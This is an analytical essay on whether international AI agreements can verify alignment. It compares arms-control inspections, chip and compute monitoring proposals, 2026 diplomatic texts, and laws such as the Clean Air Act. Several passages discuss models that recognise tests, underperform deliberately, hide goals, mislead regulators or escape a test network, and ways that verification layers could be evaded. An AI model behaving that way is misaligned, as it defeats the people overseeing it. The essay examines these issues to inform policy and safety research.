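In each period, a secret programme costs *k* and has a probability λ of producing a new weapon. If it does not, the other country detects the attempt with probability τ. *G* is what the cheating country gains from a successful weapon, compared with what it would have if caught. *S* is the total amount the two countries save by having a deal rather than an arms race or war. Leaving out a small discount for waiting, a deal without inspections can last if

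[λ + (1 − λ)τ]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the most the cheating country can expect to lose when the deal ends, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. If λ is 0.1, *k* is 0.2, *G* is 30 and *S* is 10, the temptation is 2.8. Monitoring then needs to detect only 20% of unsuccessful attempts, because the two countries have so much to lose if the deal fails.

Inspections make compliance easier to verify, but they may also help the inspecting country win a war. If one country needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow, the two cannot make a deal.

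Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq in the 1990s. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and some of his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors who searched them could have learned how to overthrow or kill him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents do so. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections to protect him, even when it had no weapons left to hide. Before the 2003 war, American intelligence analysts found little direct evidence of continuing programmes, but they discounted the lack of evidence because Iraq was good at concealment. A tester faces the same difficulty with a model that has passed every test but may be able to recognise when it is being tested.

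Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors could have proved Iraq had no banned weapons by watching every possible site continuously, which other scholars have said was impossible. They say this would have cost little compared with the war. Their argument is persuasive for factories and missiles, which have a physical location, but not for a model's hidden goal, which inspectors could miss even with full access to the weights.

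The trade-off does not explain every outcome. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because its political leaders decided the army had exaggerated the danger. In a later book, Vaynman also gives weight to uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Arms-control negotiators limited the weapons the Soviet Union could attack with, and did not try to verify that it would never attack. A missile is dangerous largely because of what a government intends to do with it, and nobody could observe that intention the way they could count silos and explosions. Alignment is also a disposition, and an AI treaty could similarly limit chips or training runs without anyone having to confirm a model's goals.

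The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest parallel to a law that requires alignment, because whether a vat of bacteria is lawful can depend on its purpose. But a secret weapons programme needs people who know its purpose, and one of them may defect, as Vladimir Pasechnik did from the Soviet programme in 1989. A model could have a hidden goal that nobody at its developer knows about, so neither defectors nor honest records would reveal it.

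The advantage of a total ban depends on recognising a violation. An analyst who saw an SS-20 after 1991 would have known it was illegal. An inspector could examine a misaligned model and not recognise it as misaligned, so a ban on such models would not have that advantage. The SALT II rule on missile types may be more useful. Under a similar rule for AI, if one copy of a model broke out of a test network, a treaty could treat every copy as able to do the same, whatever later tests showed.

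Effective verification also requires time to respond. Countries needed months or years to build enough missiles to matter, but someone could copy a model's weights to another country within hours. OpenAI was slow to discover the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that a developer might not notice in time. The standard would suit an agreement on large data centres much better than one on how models behave.

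AI negotiators should also expect the kind of argument that divided the seismologists in 1959. If a model deceives testers in 3% of runs, one country's experts might exclude the runs in which it seemed to recognise the test, while another's count them all. The countries could reduce such disputes by agreeing on the instruments, the formula and the rules for excluding data before they see any results. Even so, the Soviet and American scientists disagreed about what their own 1958 report required.

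Giving foreign inspectors a model's weights would make the transparency–security trade-off severe, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The sensor at the missile plants avoided a similar problem by showing only whether a missile was of a banned type. It worked because engineers knew which physical measurements distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones. Nobody yet knows what a similar instrument would have to measure in a model's weights to show whether the model is aligned.

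## What would an international AI agreement verify?

Some proposals for an international AI agreement would allow the most advanced systems only after someone has shown they are safe. Others would limit the chips and computation that developers use, which inspectors can measure without knowing a model's goals. Governments discussed safety testing and verification in 2026, but they have not yet agreed to let anyone check whether systems are safe or how much computing power developers use.

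### Agreements that wait for a finding of safety

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, has more than 71,000 signatories. They include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether its two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, have been met.

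Governments could measure public support with a poll or a referendum. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% of people agreed with the Statement and 5% preferred the status quo.

They could also poll scientists, but the result would depend heavily on what share of them had to agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. Asked about the consequences if AI came to outperform humans at every task, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The other 62% put the risk below 10%, two years before the Statement. That would count as a consensus if a simple majority were enough, but would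 fall far short if nine in ten had to agree.

The Statement also calls for a consensus that the development of superintelligence "will be done" safely. Scientists would therefore have to judge whether a safe method exists and predict whether developers will use it, because a careless company might ignore even a proven method.

Chinese and Western scientists have proposed more specific conditions at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. It also should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. The scientists wanted developers to be responsible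 for showing that their systems would not cross these lines. In Venice that September, they asked states to require a high-confidence safety case before the release of any model above set capability thresholds.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that some agents may have crossed the line on cyberattacks, depending on how much harm counts as serious. The line on misleading regulators is much harder to apply, because a model that had crossed it could also mislead the officials checking it. Under the Venice proposal, those officials would work for the developer's own government, so other countries would still need a way to check their findings.

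Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty would still need a rule for disagreements between institutes. Requiring every institute to agree to a pause would let models go ahead that some of them considered dangerous, but if one institute could order a pause alone, a government could use it to stop a rival's best model.

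### A limit on computation

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence built with anything like current methods likely to cause human extinction. They argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". Their draft agreement would therefore stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as alignment research takes, possibly decades. People could keep using existing models.

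The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, would have exceeded the limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

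To enforce these limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence and police agencies would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reports, data on power use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors would also track new chips from the few companies that make them, to prevent smuggling.

Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the chips in these facilities were running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would need continuous physical access at first, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some visits.

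The 16-chip limit makes the ban much harder to evade than the approval rule. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. They would reach 10^22 in 18 days, so someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could easily carry out a run that needed approval.

Researchers could weaken the limits on chips by finding ways to train better models with the same computation, so the agreement would also ban research that advances general AI or undermines the monitoring, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods,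 since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of secret research.

Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If anyone were caught working towards superintelligence, coalition members could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

Somebody would still have to judge alignment before the halt could end. The suggested conditions for lifting it include years of successful results in alignment research and an established consensus that the field's methods work on superintelligence. The draft therefore postpones the question that the Statement leaves open, and two rival governments might have to answer it together.

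### How long could the limits last?

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would work if governments adopted it immediately, but give several reasons it might not last. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to a single chip after two and a half. Home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring them morally undesirable even if it were possible.

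This is their main reason for restricting research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Even a limited leak could matter, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. An approach to AI that needed few chips could make the monitoring useless.

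The research limits also depend on people who know about a secret project and might reveal it. AI agents could do much of the same work with fewer human witnesses. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress, which makes this weakness more serious than it was when Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025.

Another weakness is that the chips would still exist. A country that expelled the inspectors from a site with a million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit, in 29 days. Nobody knows whether that would produce superintelligence, but other countries would have only a month to respond. If the coalition instead destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of current AI, and hope that strong monitoring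 and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough.

They also accept that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, but a government that put the chance at one in 10,000 might find these drawbacks harder to justify and prefer a weaker agreement.

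### What could inspectors learn from chips?

Other researchers have studied how inspectors would do this work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the uses a country declares are what it claims and follow the rules, and that it has no large undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

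1. Security features inside the chips record what they do. These could give the most accurate results, but countries may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips might need replacing.
2. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing chips.
3. Sensors measure such things as power use, so that inspectors can estimate how much computing took place and compare it with the declared total.
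4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Each country's intelligence services gather evidence of their own.

Baker and colleagues say that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. With several layers, one could also detect a violation that another missed. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. But a government that staffed a secret project with loyal people might defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the foreign spies at once. All three technical layers would then miss the violation 12.5% of the time.

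Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon. The technical layers will probably be possible to evade until researchers solve several problems, such as how to build secure sensors and how to detect code designed to fool inspectors.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one country could find another's chips, rule out a large training run and confirm the results of a model evaluation. To locate chips, inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or each chip could answer coded messages from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. Someone trying to cheat could delay the reply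 but couldn't speed it up. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a different device could then answer in its place.

To help inspectors rule out a large training run, a data centre could keep a register of every job. Inspectors could re-run a sample on computers that both countries trust, then calculate whether the chip time they couldn't confirm was enough for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 95% of them, the other 15,000 are enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations, half the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. After two such months, the unconfirmed time would be enough to just exceed the limit. A site with a million chips would have to account for more than 99.9% of its time in a single month to rule out a run above the limit.

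Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips that writes text for users only needs to send out a small stream of words, while chips that train a model together must exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days over a link that carries a megabyte a second. Training normally requires many thousands of exchanges. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach promising because inspectors would not need to see any code, but new methods of training across distant sites could weaken it.

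### Where checking behaviour meets the alignment problem

These methods become less useful as the treaty's questions move from chips to the models that run on them.

| What one country wants to know about another | How it could check | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Where its AI chips are | Inspections, cameras and chips that report their location | Smuggled chips or stolen keys |
| Whether it has exceeded a training limit | Job registers, repeated jobs, network taps, sensors and slow connections | Training spread over many small sites, or more efficient algorithms |
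| Whether the model it submitted for testing is the one it uses | Secure chips that confirm the code and weights are the same | A state that can break the chips' security |
| Whether the model has a dangerous capability | Agreed tests | Poor tests, or a model that underperforms deliberately |
| Whether the model will behave as agreed | Agreed tests, as partial evidence | A model that recognises the tests |

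If an American developer submitted the accounts model for testing, secure chips could let Chinese inspectors confirm that American companies were using the same version, without obtaining its weights. The inspectors would still not know whether the model had recognised their tests. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even after engineers solve the security problems, because the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

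They wanted to study an agreement that would allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case. But the field understood AI safety too poorly to discuss that goal in detail, so they used limits on training computation as a substitute.

Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. Of their suggestions, this one raises the alignment problem most directly. They think such training is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but warn that for more capable systems it may be extremely difficult, "akin to the general AI alignment problem". A treaty that relied on these refusals would need someone to confirm that the systems would still refuse in situations nobody had tested.

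They also suggest that an AI system trusted by both countries could examine a model and report the result without revealing any secrets. But each country would first have to verify that the AI inspector was honest, which is the same problem as verifying the original model.

Baker and colleagues explain how inspectors could confirm that a model scored below a set level on a risk test. They treat whether such a score makes the world safer as a separate question that others must answer.

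### What governments have agreed to check

No government had accepted international inspection of AI chips or models in any of the main diplomatic texts of late 2026.

| Text | Who issued or signed it | What it commits anyone to check |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing, though it calls for compulsory testing |
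| US–China dialogue, September | The United States and China | Nothing |
| Paris Call, November | Nine governments and nine companies | Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Proposal for a UN framework, November | The UN Secretary-General | Nothing until countries negotiate it |

The September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), comes closest to demanding verification. In it, the leaders ask companies to accept compulsory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds, but they do not say what it would verify. The institution could check training computation with the methods that Baker and colleagues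 describe, but no method exists for checking that models are under control.

The Paris Call of November 9 contains firmer promises, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full. Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Google and Meta did not. The governments that signed included France, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not the United States or China.

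Developers promised to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A company that now gives evaluators only a model's outputs could argue that it already complies. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms has fewer qualifications, and an inspector could test such a mechanism with a drill.

Signatories also committed to developing a common framework for evaluating risks, including misalignment and loss of control, and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. This could make models easier to compare, but the Call doesn't require anyone to show that a model is aligned, and it sets no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth.

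Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he spoke at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados and wanted independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

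The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said a new UN scientific panel could give all countries the same evidence. He also compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned trust because governments held their makers to account. The comparison supports his case for accountability, but aviation regulators also had accepted ways to test a wing. A UN framework could require companies to report incidents and admit evaluators within a year. Companies could meet a requirement to verify alignment only if research produced a way to do it, which a negotiating deadline can't guarantee.

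During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China, whose participation in an agreement matters most, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions verification. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

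On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that President Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue between the two countries includes no commitment to slow AI development.

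Exchanging test methods could still be useful, since the two countries could more easily agree about a result if they had already agreed how to measure it. But it would not give either country access to the other's models, and the incident channel depends on each government to report its own failures. Scher and colleagues suggest that their agreement could begin with transparency and confidence-building measures of this kind, but the agreement's limits on training would eventually require American and Chinese inspectors to enter each other's data centres.

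## Should a law demand proof that science cannot yet supply?

Some researchers think legislators should require proof of safety even though no method of verifying alignment exists. They argue that this would put the burden of proof on the companies that create the danger and give them a reason to invent a method. Critics reply that if nobody can meet the requirement, officials must either stop development or let the requirement lapse.

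### Who should bear the burden?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to demonstrate that those systems are safe. Aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical devices already face rigorous safety certification. The co-authors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

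Fairness is a strong argument for demanding proof. A developer chooses to build a model, expects to profit from it, and controls the weights and records needed to assess it. Most of the people the model might harm had no say in that choice. If nobody can tell whether the model is safe, it seems fairer for the developer to lose sales than for others to bear the risk.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) also argue in *Provably safe systems* that requiring proof might lead AI companies to invest in safety research, just as drug companies invest heavily in clinical trials because they cannot sell a drug without evidence. The paper cites an estimate that spending on AI safety research in 2023 would be less than $150 million, compared with $63 billion on cosmetic surgery.

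Drug law is weaker evidence that a legal demand can produce a new method, because scientists already had the method when Congress began requiring proof that drugs work in 1962. British researchers had published a randomised trial of the tuberculosis drug streptomycin in 1948. The Clean Air Act of 1970 is a better test, because it set limits on car emissions that no carmaker could yet meet.

### How Congress forced carmakers to clean up

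In the late 1960s, federal officials could limit car emissions only as far as existing technology allowed, and progress was slow. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that drivers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars and that the government therefore had to act.

On December 31, 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from 1975 models to at least 90% below 1970 levels. Lawmakers knew that the necessary technology did not exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade body for makers of emission controls. The law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year if carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them and had shown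 that no effective technology was available.

In 1972, five companies asked the EPA to suspend the emission limits. The federal appeals court ruling on the dispute, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Circuit, 1973), records that only one of 500 test cars had met the limits and that none had covered 50,000 miles, the distance over which the controls had to keep working. The EPA still refused the suspension because it predicted that the companies could comply in time.

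The EPA made its prediction by multiplying a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for deterioration. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars it used an average factor of 0.80, which meant emissions would fall as the car aged. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams a mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor gave 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, below the legal limit of 0.41, and the Academy's gave 0.75, above the limit.

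In February 1973, the court sent the decision back to the EPA. It agreed that carmakers had to prove the technology was unavailable, since they held the test data. But their data supported that conclusion, so the EPA had to show its contrary prediction was reliable. The court also weighed the harm each possible mistake could do. A year's delay would add little pollution, while a limit that companies could not meet might do serious economic damage. The judges thought the EPA would never use its theoretical power to shut down the industry, because about one American job in seven depended on cars.

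That April, EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus granted the extra year and set interim limits. The figures below come from his decision, reproduced in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973).

| Cars | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|
| No emission controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 federal limit | 3.0 | 28 |
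| 1975 limit set by Congress | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| 1975 interim limit, other states | 1.5 | 15 |

Ruckelshaus expected the California limits to require a catalytic converter on every new passenger car sold there. A converter passes the exhaust over metals that help turn the pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. California had about a tenth of the national market, so companies could learn to mass-produce converters before they had to supply them nationwide. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the EPA also required unleaded petrol for cars with converters.

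Almost all carmakers began installing converters in their 1975 models. Congress and the EPA then postponed the original limits again. In 1977, Congress set new deadlines of 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, five and six years later than first required. The law forced carmakers to use converters, but only because officials accepted large but partial emissions cuts in the meantime.

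### Why it worked for exhaust

Engineers could already measure car emissions, so Congress could write the goal as a number and the EPA could tell whether a car met it. Companies could also test their designs to see which was cleaner. But an AI developer can't be sure which of two methods worked better at removing hidden goals from a model, because the model may just have become better at recognising tests.

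Carmakers also started with a promising device, the catalytic converter, which the engineer Eugene Houdry had developed for cars in the 1950s, though leaded petrol soon ruined it. The remaining work was mostly engineering to make converters durable, cheap and compatible with the fuel. Verifying alignment may require a scientific discovery, which is much harder to schedule.

In 1972, an appeals court held that the federal government could demand car safety technology that did not yet exist. But it blocked a rule on airbags because officials had specified the crash-test dummy too loosely for tests to give consistent results. Partly for political reasons, airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the late 1990s. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the airbag rule with the Clean Air Act and argue that implementation strongly affects what such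 rules achieve.

Even an accurate test can be cheated. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. American researchers had exposed the difference by attaching instruments to cars in normal driving. Monitoring a model in ordinary use could similarly catch one that often misbehaves outside tests, but not one that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises.

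The court also recognized that demanding more than companies can deliver could hurt the company that had made the most progress. In 1973 Ford was ahead of General Motors in cutting emissions, but the equipment that made its cars cleaner also made them perform worse. If the EPA relaxed the limits at the last moment to help the slower company, Ford would have spent money to make its cars less attractive to buyers. An AI developer that delayed a model to do safety research would be at a similar disadvantage if the government later waived the requirement for everyone.

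### What happens when nobody can comply

Enforcing a duty that no developer can meet amounts to a ban. Officials who don't want a ban can postpone the duty, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk systems, or accept paperwork in place of proof. Accepting paperwork may be worse than having no duty, because customers may trust a model they would otherwise have treated cautiously.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine four common proposals for regulating AI and warn that rules written without regard to feasibility could end up as "window dressing".

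| Proposal | What it needs in order to work | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Information that developers can collect | Reliable explanations of why a model gives an answer |
| Registration | A criterion that identifies dangerous models | A clear link between the criterion and the danger |
| Licensing | A standard to apply before release | A defined use to test for, and a rule for when an updated model needs a new licence |
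| Auditing | Agreed measurements and independent auditors | Consensus on what to measure, and enough access |

A New York City law required bias audits of automated hiring tools before anyone had settled what an auditor should measure, and the city twice delayed enforcement while it answered questions. Separately, the hiring-software company HireVue advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit. According to Guha and colleagues, the company appears to have severely limited the audit's scope, and people had to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the result.

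Guha and colleagues also doubt some claims about danger, partly because Wikipedia gave much the same information about making a pandemic virus as ChatGPT did. That comparison is out of date because models have improved so much since then, but the argument about feasibility does not depend on it.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, explain why crash tests are a poor precedent for testing AI. A car that protects its passengers at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them in a similar crash at 30, because physics connects the two. No comparable theory connects a model's answers in a test to its answers elsewhere. In their example, a talking toy refuses every dangerous request in a test because they all contain the word "help", so it might answer a dangerous request that begins "provide instructions".

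Regulation does not always need a causal theory. Trials in representative patients showed that lithium worked, so doctors prescribed it for decades without knowing how. But models can behave differently because someone is testing them, which patients' bodies usually do not do.

### Zero risk of cancer

American food law shows what can happen to an absolute standard over time. The Delaney Clause of 1958 bars any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

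Officials soon had trouble with the standard. In 1977, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after studies linked it to cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban within months and required a warning label instead. It dropped that requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the cancers in rats did not indicate a danger to people.

In the 1980s, the FDA tried to make an exception for trivial risks by approving Orange No. 17, a dye it estimated to carry a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 19 billion. A court ruled in 1987 that the clause allowed no such exception. In 1996, Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and set a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm for them. The clause still applies to other additives, and the FDA used it in January 2025 to withdraw approval of Red No. 3 for use in food.

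This history mostly supports the critics, since the clause barred a negligible risk while Congress exempted a popular product. But regulators could at least apply the clause, because it took effect when a substance was found to cause cancer and did not require proof that a substance never could. A similar clause for deception would be about as sweeping as a literal reading of the Sanders–Casar ban.

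The rest of the 1958 law is more encouraging for those who want developers to bear the burden of proof. It required manufacturers to show that new additives were safe, which the FDA interpreted as reasonable certainty that they were not harmful. Companies could meet that standard with animal studies. This burden was workable because the law required proof that science could supply.

### What would a mathematical proof of safety prove?

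Tegmark, Russell and their co-authors accept that testing cannot provide enough proof for dangerous AI systems, and propose using mathematics instead. Dalrymple and colleagues describe systems with three parts. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier might produce a complete proof or an upper limit on the chance of failure.

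For the accounts model, the specification might be that no money goes to a new bank account until the supplier has confirmed the details by telephone. The world model would cover the bank, the telephone system and anyone who might interfere. A proof could show that the software never pays without a recorded confirmation. But if the world model assumes that only the supplier can answer the supplier's number, the proof doesn't cover cases where a thief has diverted the call.

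Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each of *n* steps. A system that is safe according to the model will then be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

With an error rate of one in a million per payment and a million payments a year, the guaranteed chance of a year without errors is only 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100 million.

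They also suggest requiring the proof to hold whatever people do. This avoids having to predict what the thief will do, but it can make the system useless. If anyone might answer the telephone and say anything, no call can prove that a payment is safe, and the only provably safe choice is never to pay a new account.

Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and have chips run only programs that have a proof of compliance. They expect that deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify easily. Instead, neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would rewrite those methods as ordinary code with proofs attached. If governments required such chips today, frontier models could not run on them.

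Some knowledge may also be hard to rewrite as a program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist who can program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method they use to recognise their mother. Much of what language models do may be closer to recognising a face than to steering a rocket.

Other critics doubt that a proof is possible at all. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good answer to Goertzel, but it does not help with specifying "harm" or "deception", which they acknowledge are hard to define formally. *Incompleteness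 of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds to the impossibility results on certifying alignment.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

Finding proofs used to be one of the main obstacles. Proving that the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of code, was correct took roughly 20 person-years. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon do such work much faster. Checking a proof was already easy, since a 300-line program can do it, and people who use the program don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

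Their prediction has held up well. By late 2026, AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that coding agents could make formal verification practical for many parts of computer infrastructure where it was previously too expensive. A law could soon reasonably demand a proof that the limits in the program controlling payments cannot be bypassed.

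The progress in automated proof helps much less with verifying the model itself. Mathematicians had agreed on what the open problems meant before AI solved them, but nobody has written an agreed formal statement of "this model will not deceive its overseers" for a theorem prover to prove.

### Stop or waive?

Supporters and critics of demanding proof can agree on all of this and still disagree about what should happen when a developer fails to supply it. In 1972, EPA official George Allen argued against suspending the emission limits because the agency could correct a limit that was too strict, but probably not one that was too lenient. The court thought being too strict was the greater danger. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have a stronger version of Allen's argument, because nobody could correct that mistake.

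The answer depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose waiting costs $1 trillion a year in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $200 trillion. If releasing unverified models has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, the expected loss is $10 trillion, which would justify waiting up to ten years for a method that removed the risk. If the chance is 0.1%, waiting is justified for only about ten weeks. If half the risk comes from developers in countries without the law, both periods halve.

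The answer also depends on when a verification method is likely to arrive. If the chance is 10% each year, there is still a 35% chance of having no method after ten years. Nobody has good evidence for any such figure. Congress and the EPA could tell roughly how far carmakers were from the emissions limit from their test results, and still misjudged when carmakers would meet it by five years or more.

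People who think the risk justifies an indefinite wait can reasonably support a condition that nobody can yet meet, but they should admit that it is a ban. They should not count on it to protect anyone if the government would waive it once it threatened a large industry. Developers who expect a waiver will also have little reason to pay for the missing science.

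## How can AI rules stay meaningful while alignment cannot be verified?

Legislators who want neither a ban nor an empty formality can write rules about facts that officials can check now, such as how much computation a developer used or which bank accounts a model can access. These facts don't show that a model is aligned, but rules about them can limit the harm a misaligned model does or make it more likely that someone notices the misalignment in time.

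| Rule | What officials can check | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties above a compute or capability threshold | Training records, or scores on agreed tests | Get more ability from less computation, or test half-heartedly |
| Incident reports | Whether the developer reported a known incident on time | Avoid looking for incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Whether an employer punished someone for a report | Let very few people see the evidence |
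| Penalties for false safety statements | What the company said and what it knew | Say less |
| Access for outside researchers | Who got access, to what, and when | Delay, or attach restrictive terms |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Whether a policy exists and how much it covers | Put the model in a subsidiary with few assets |
| Limits on a model's uses and powers | Permissions, network connections and logs | Let customers give the model wider powers |

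### Which developers should have duties?

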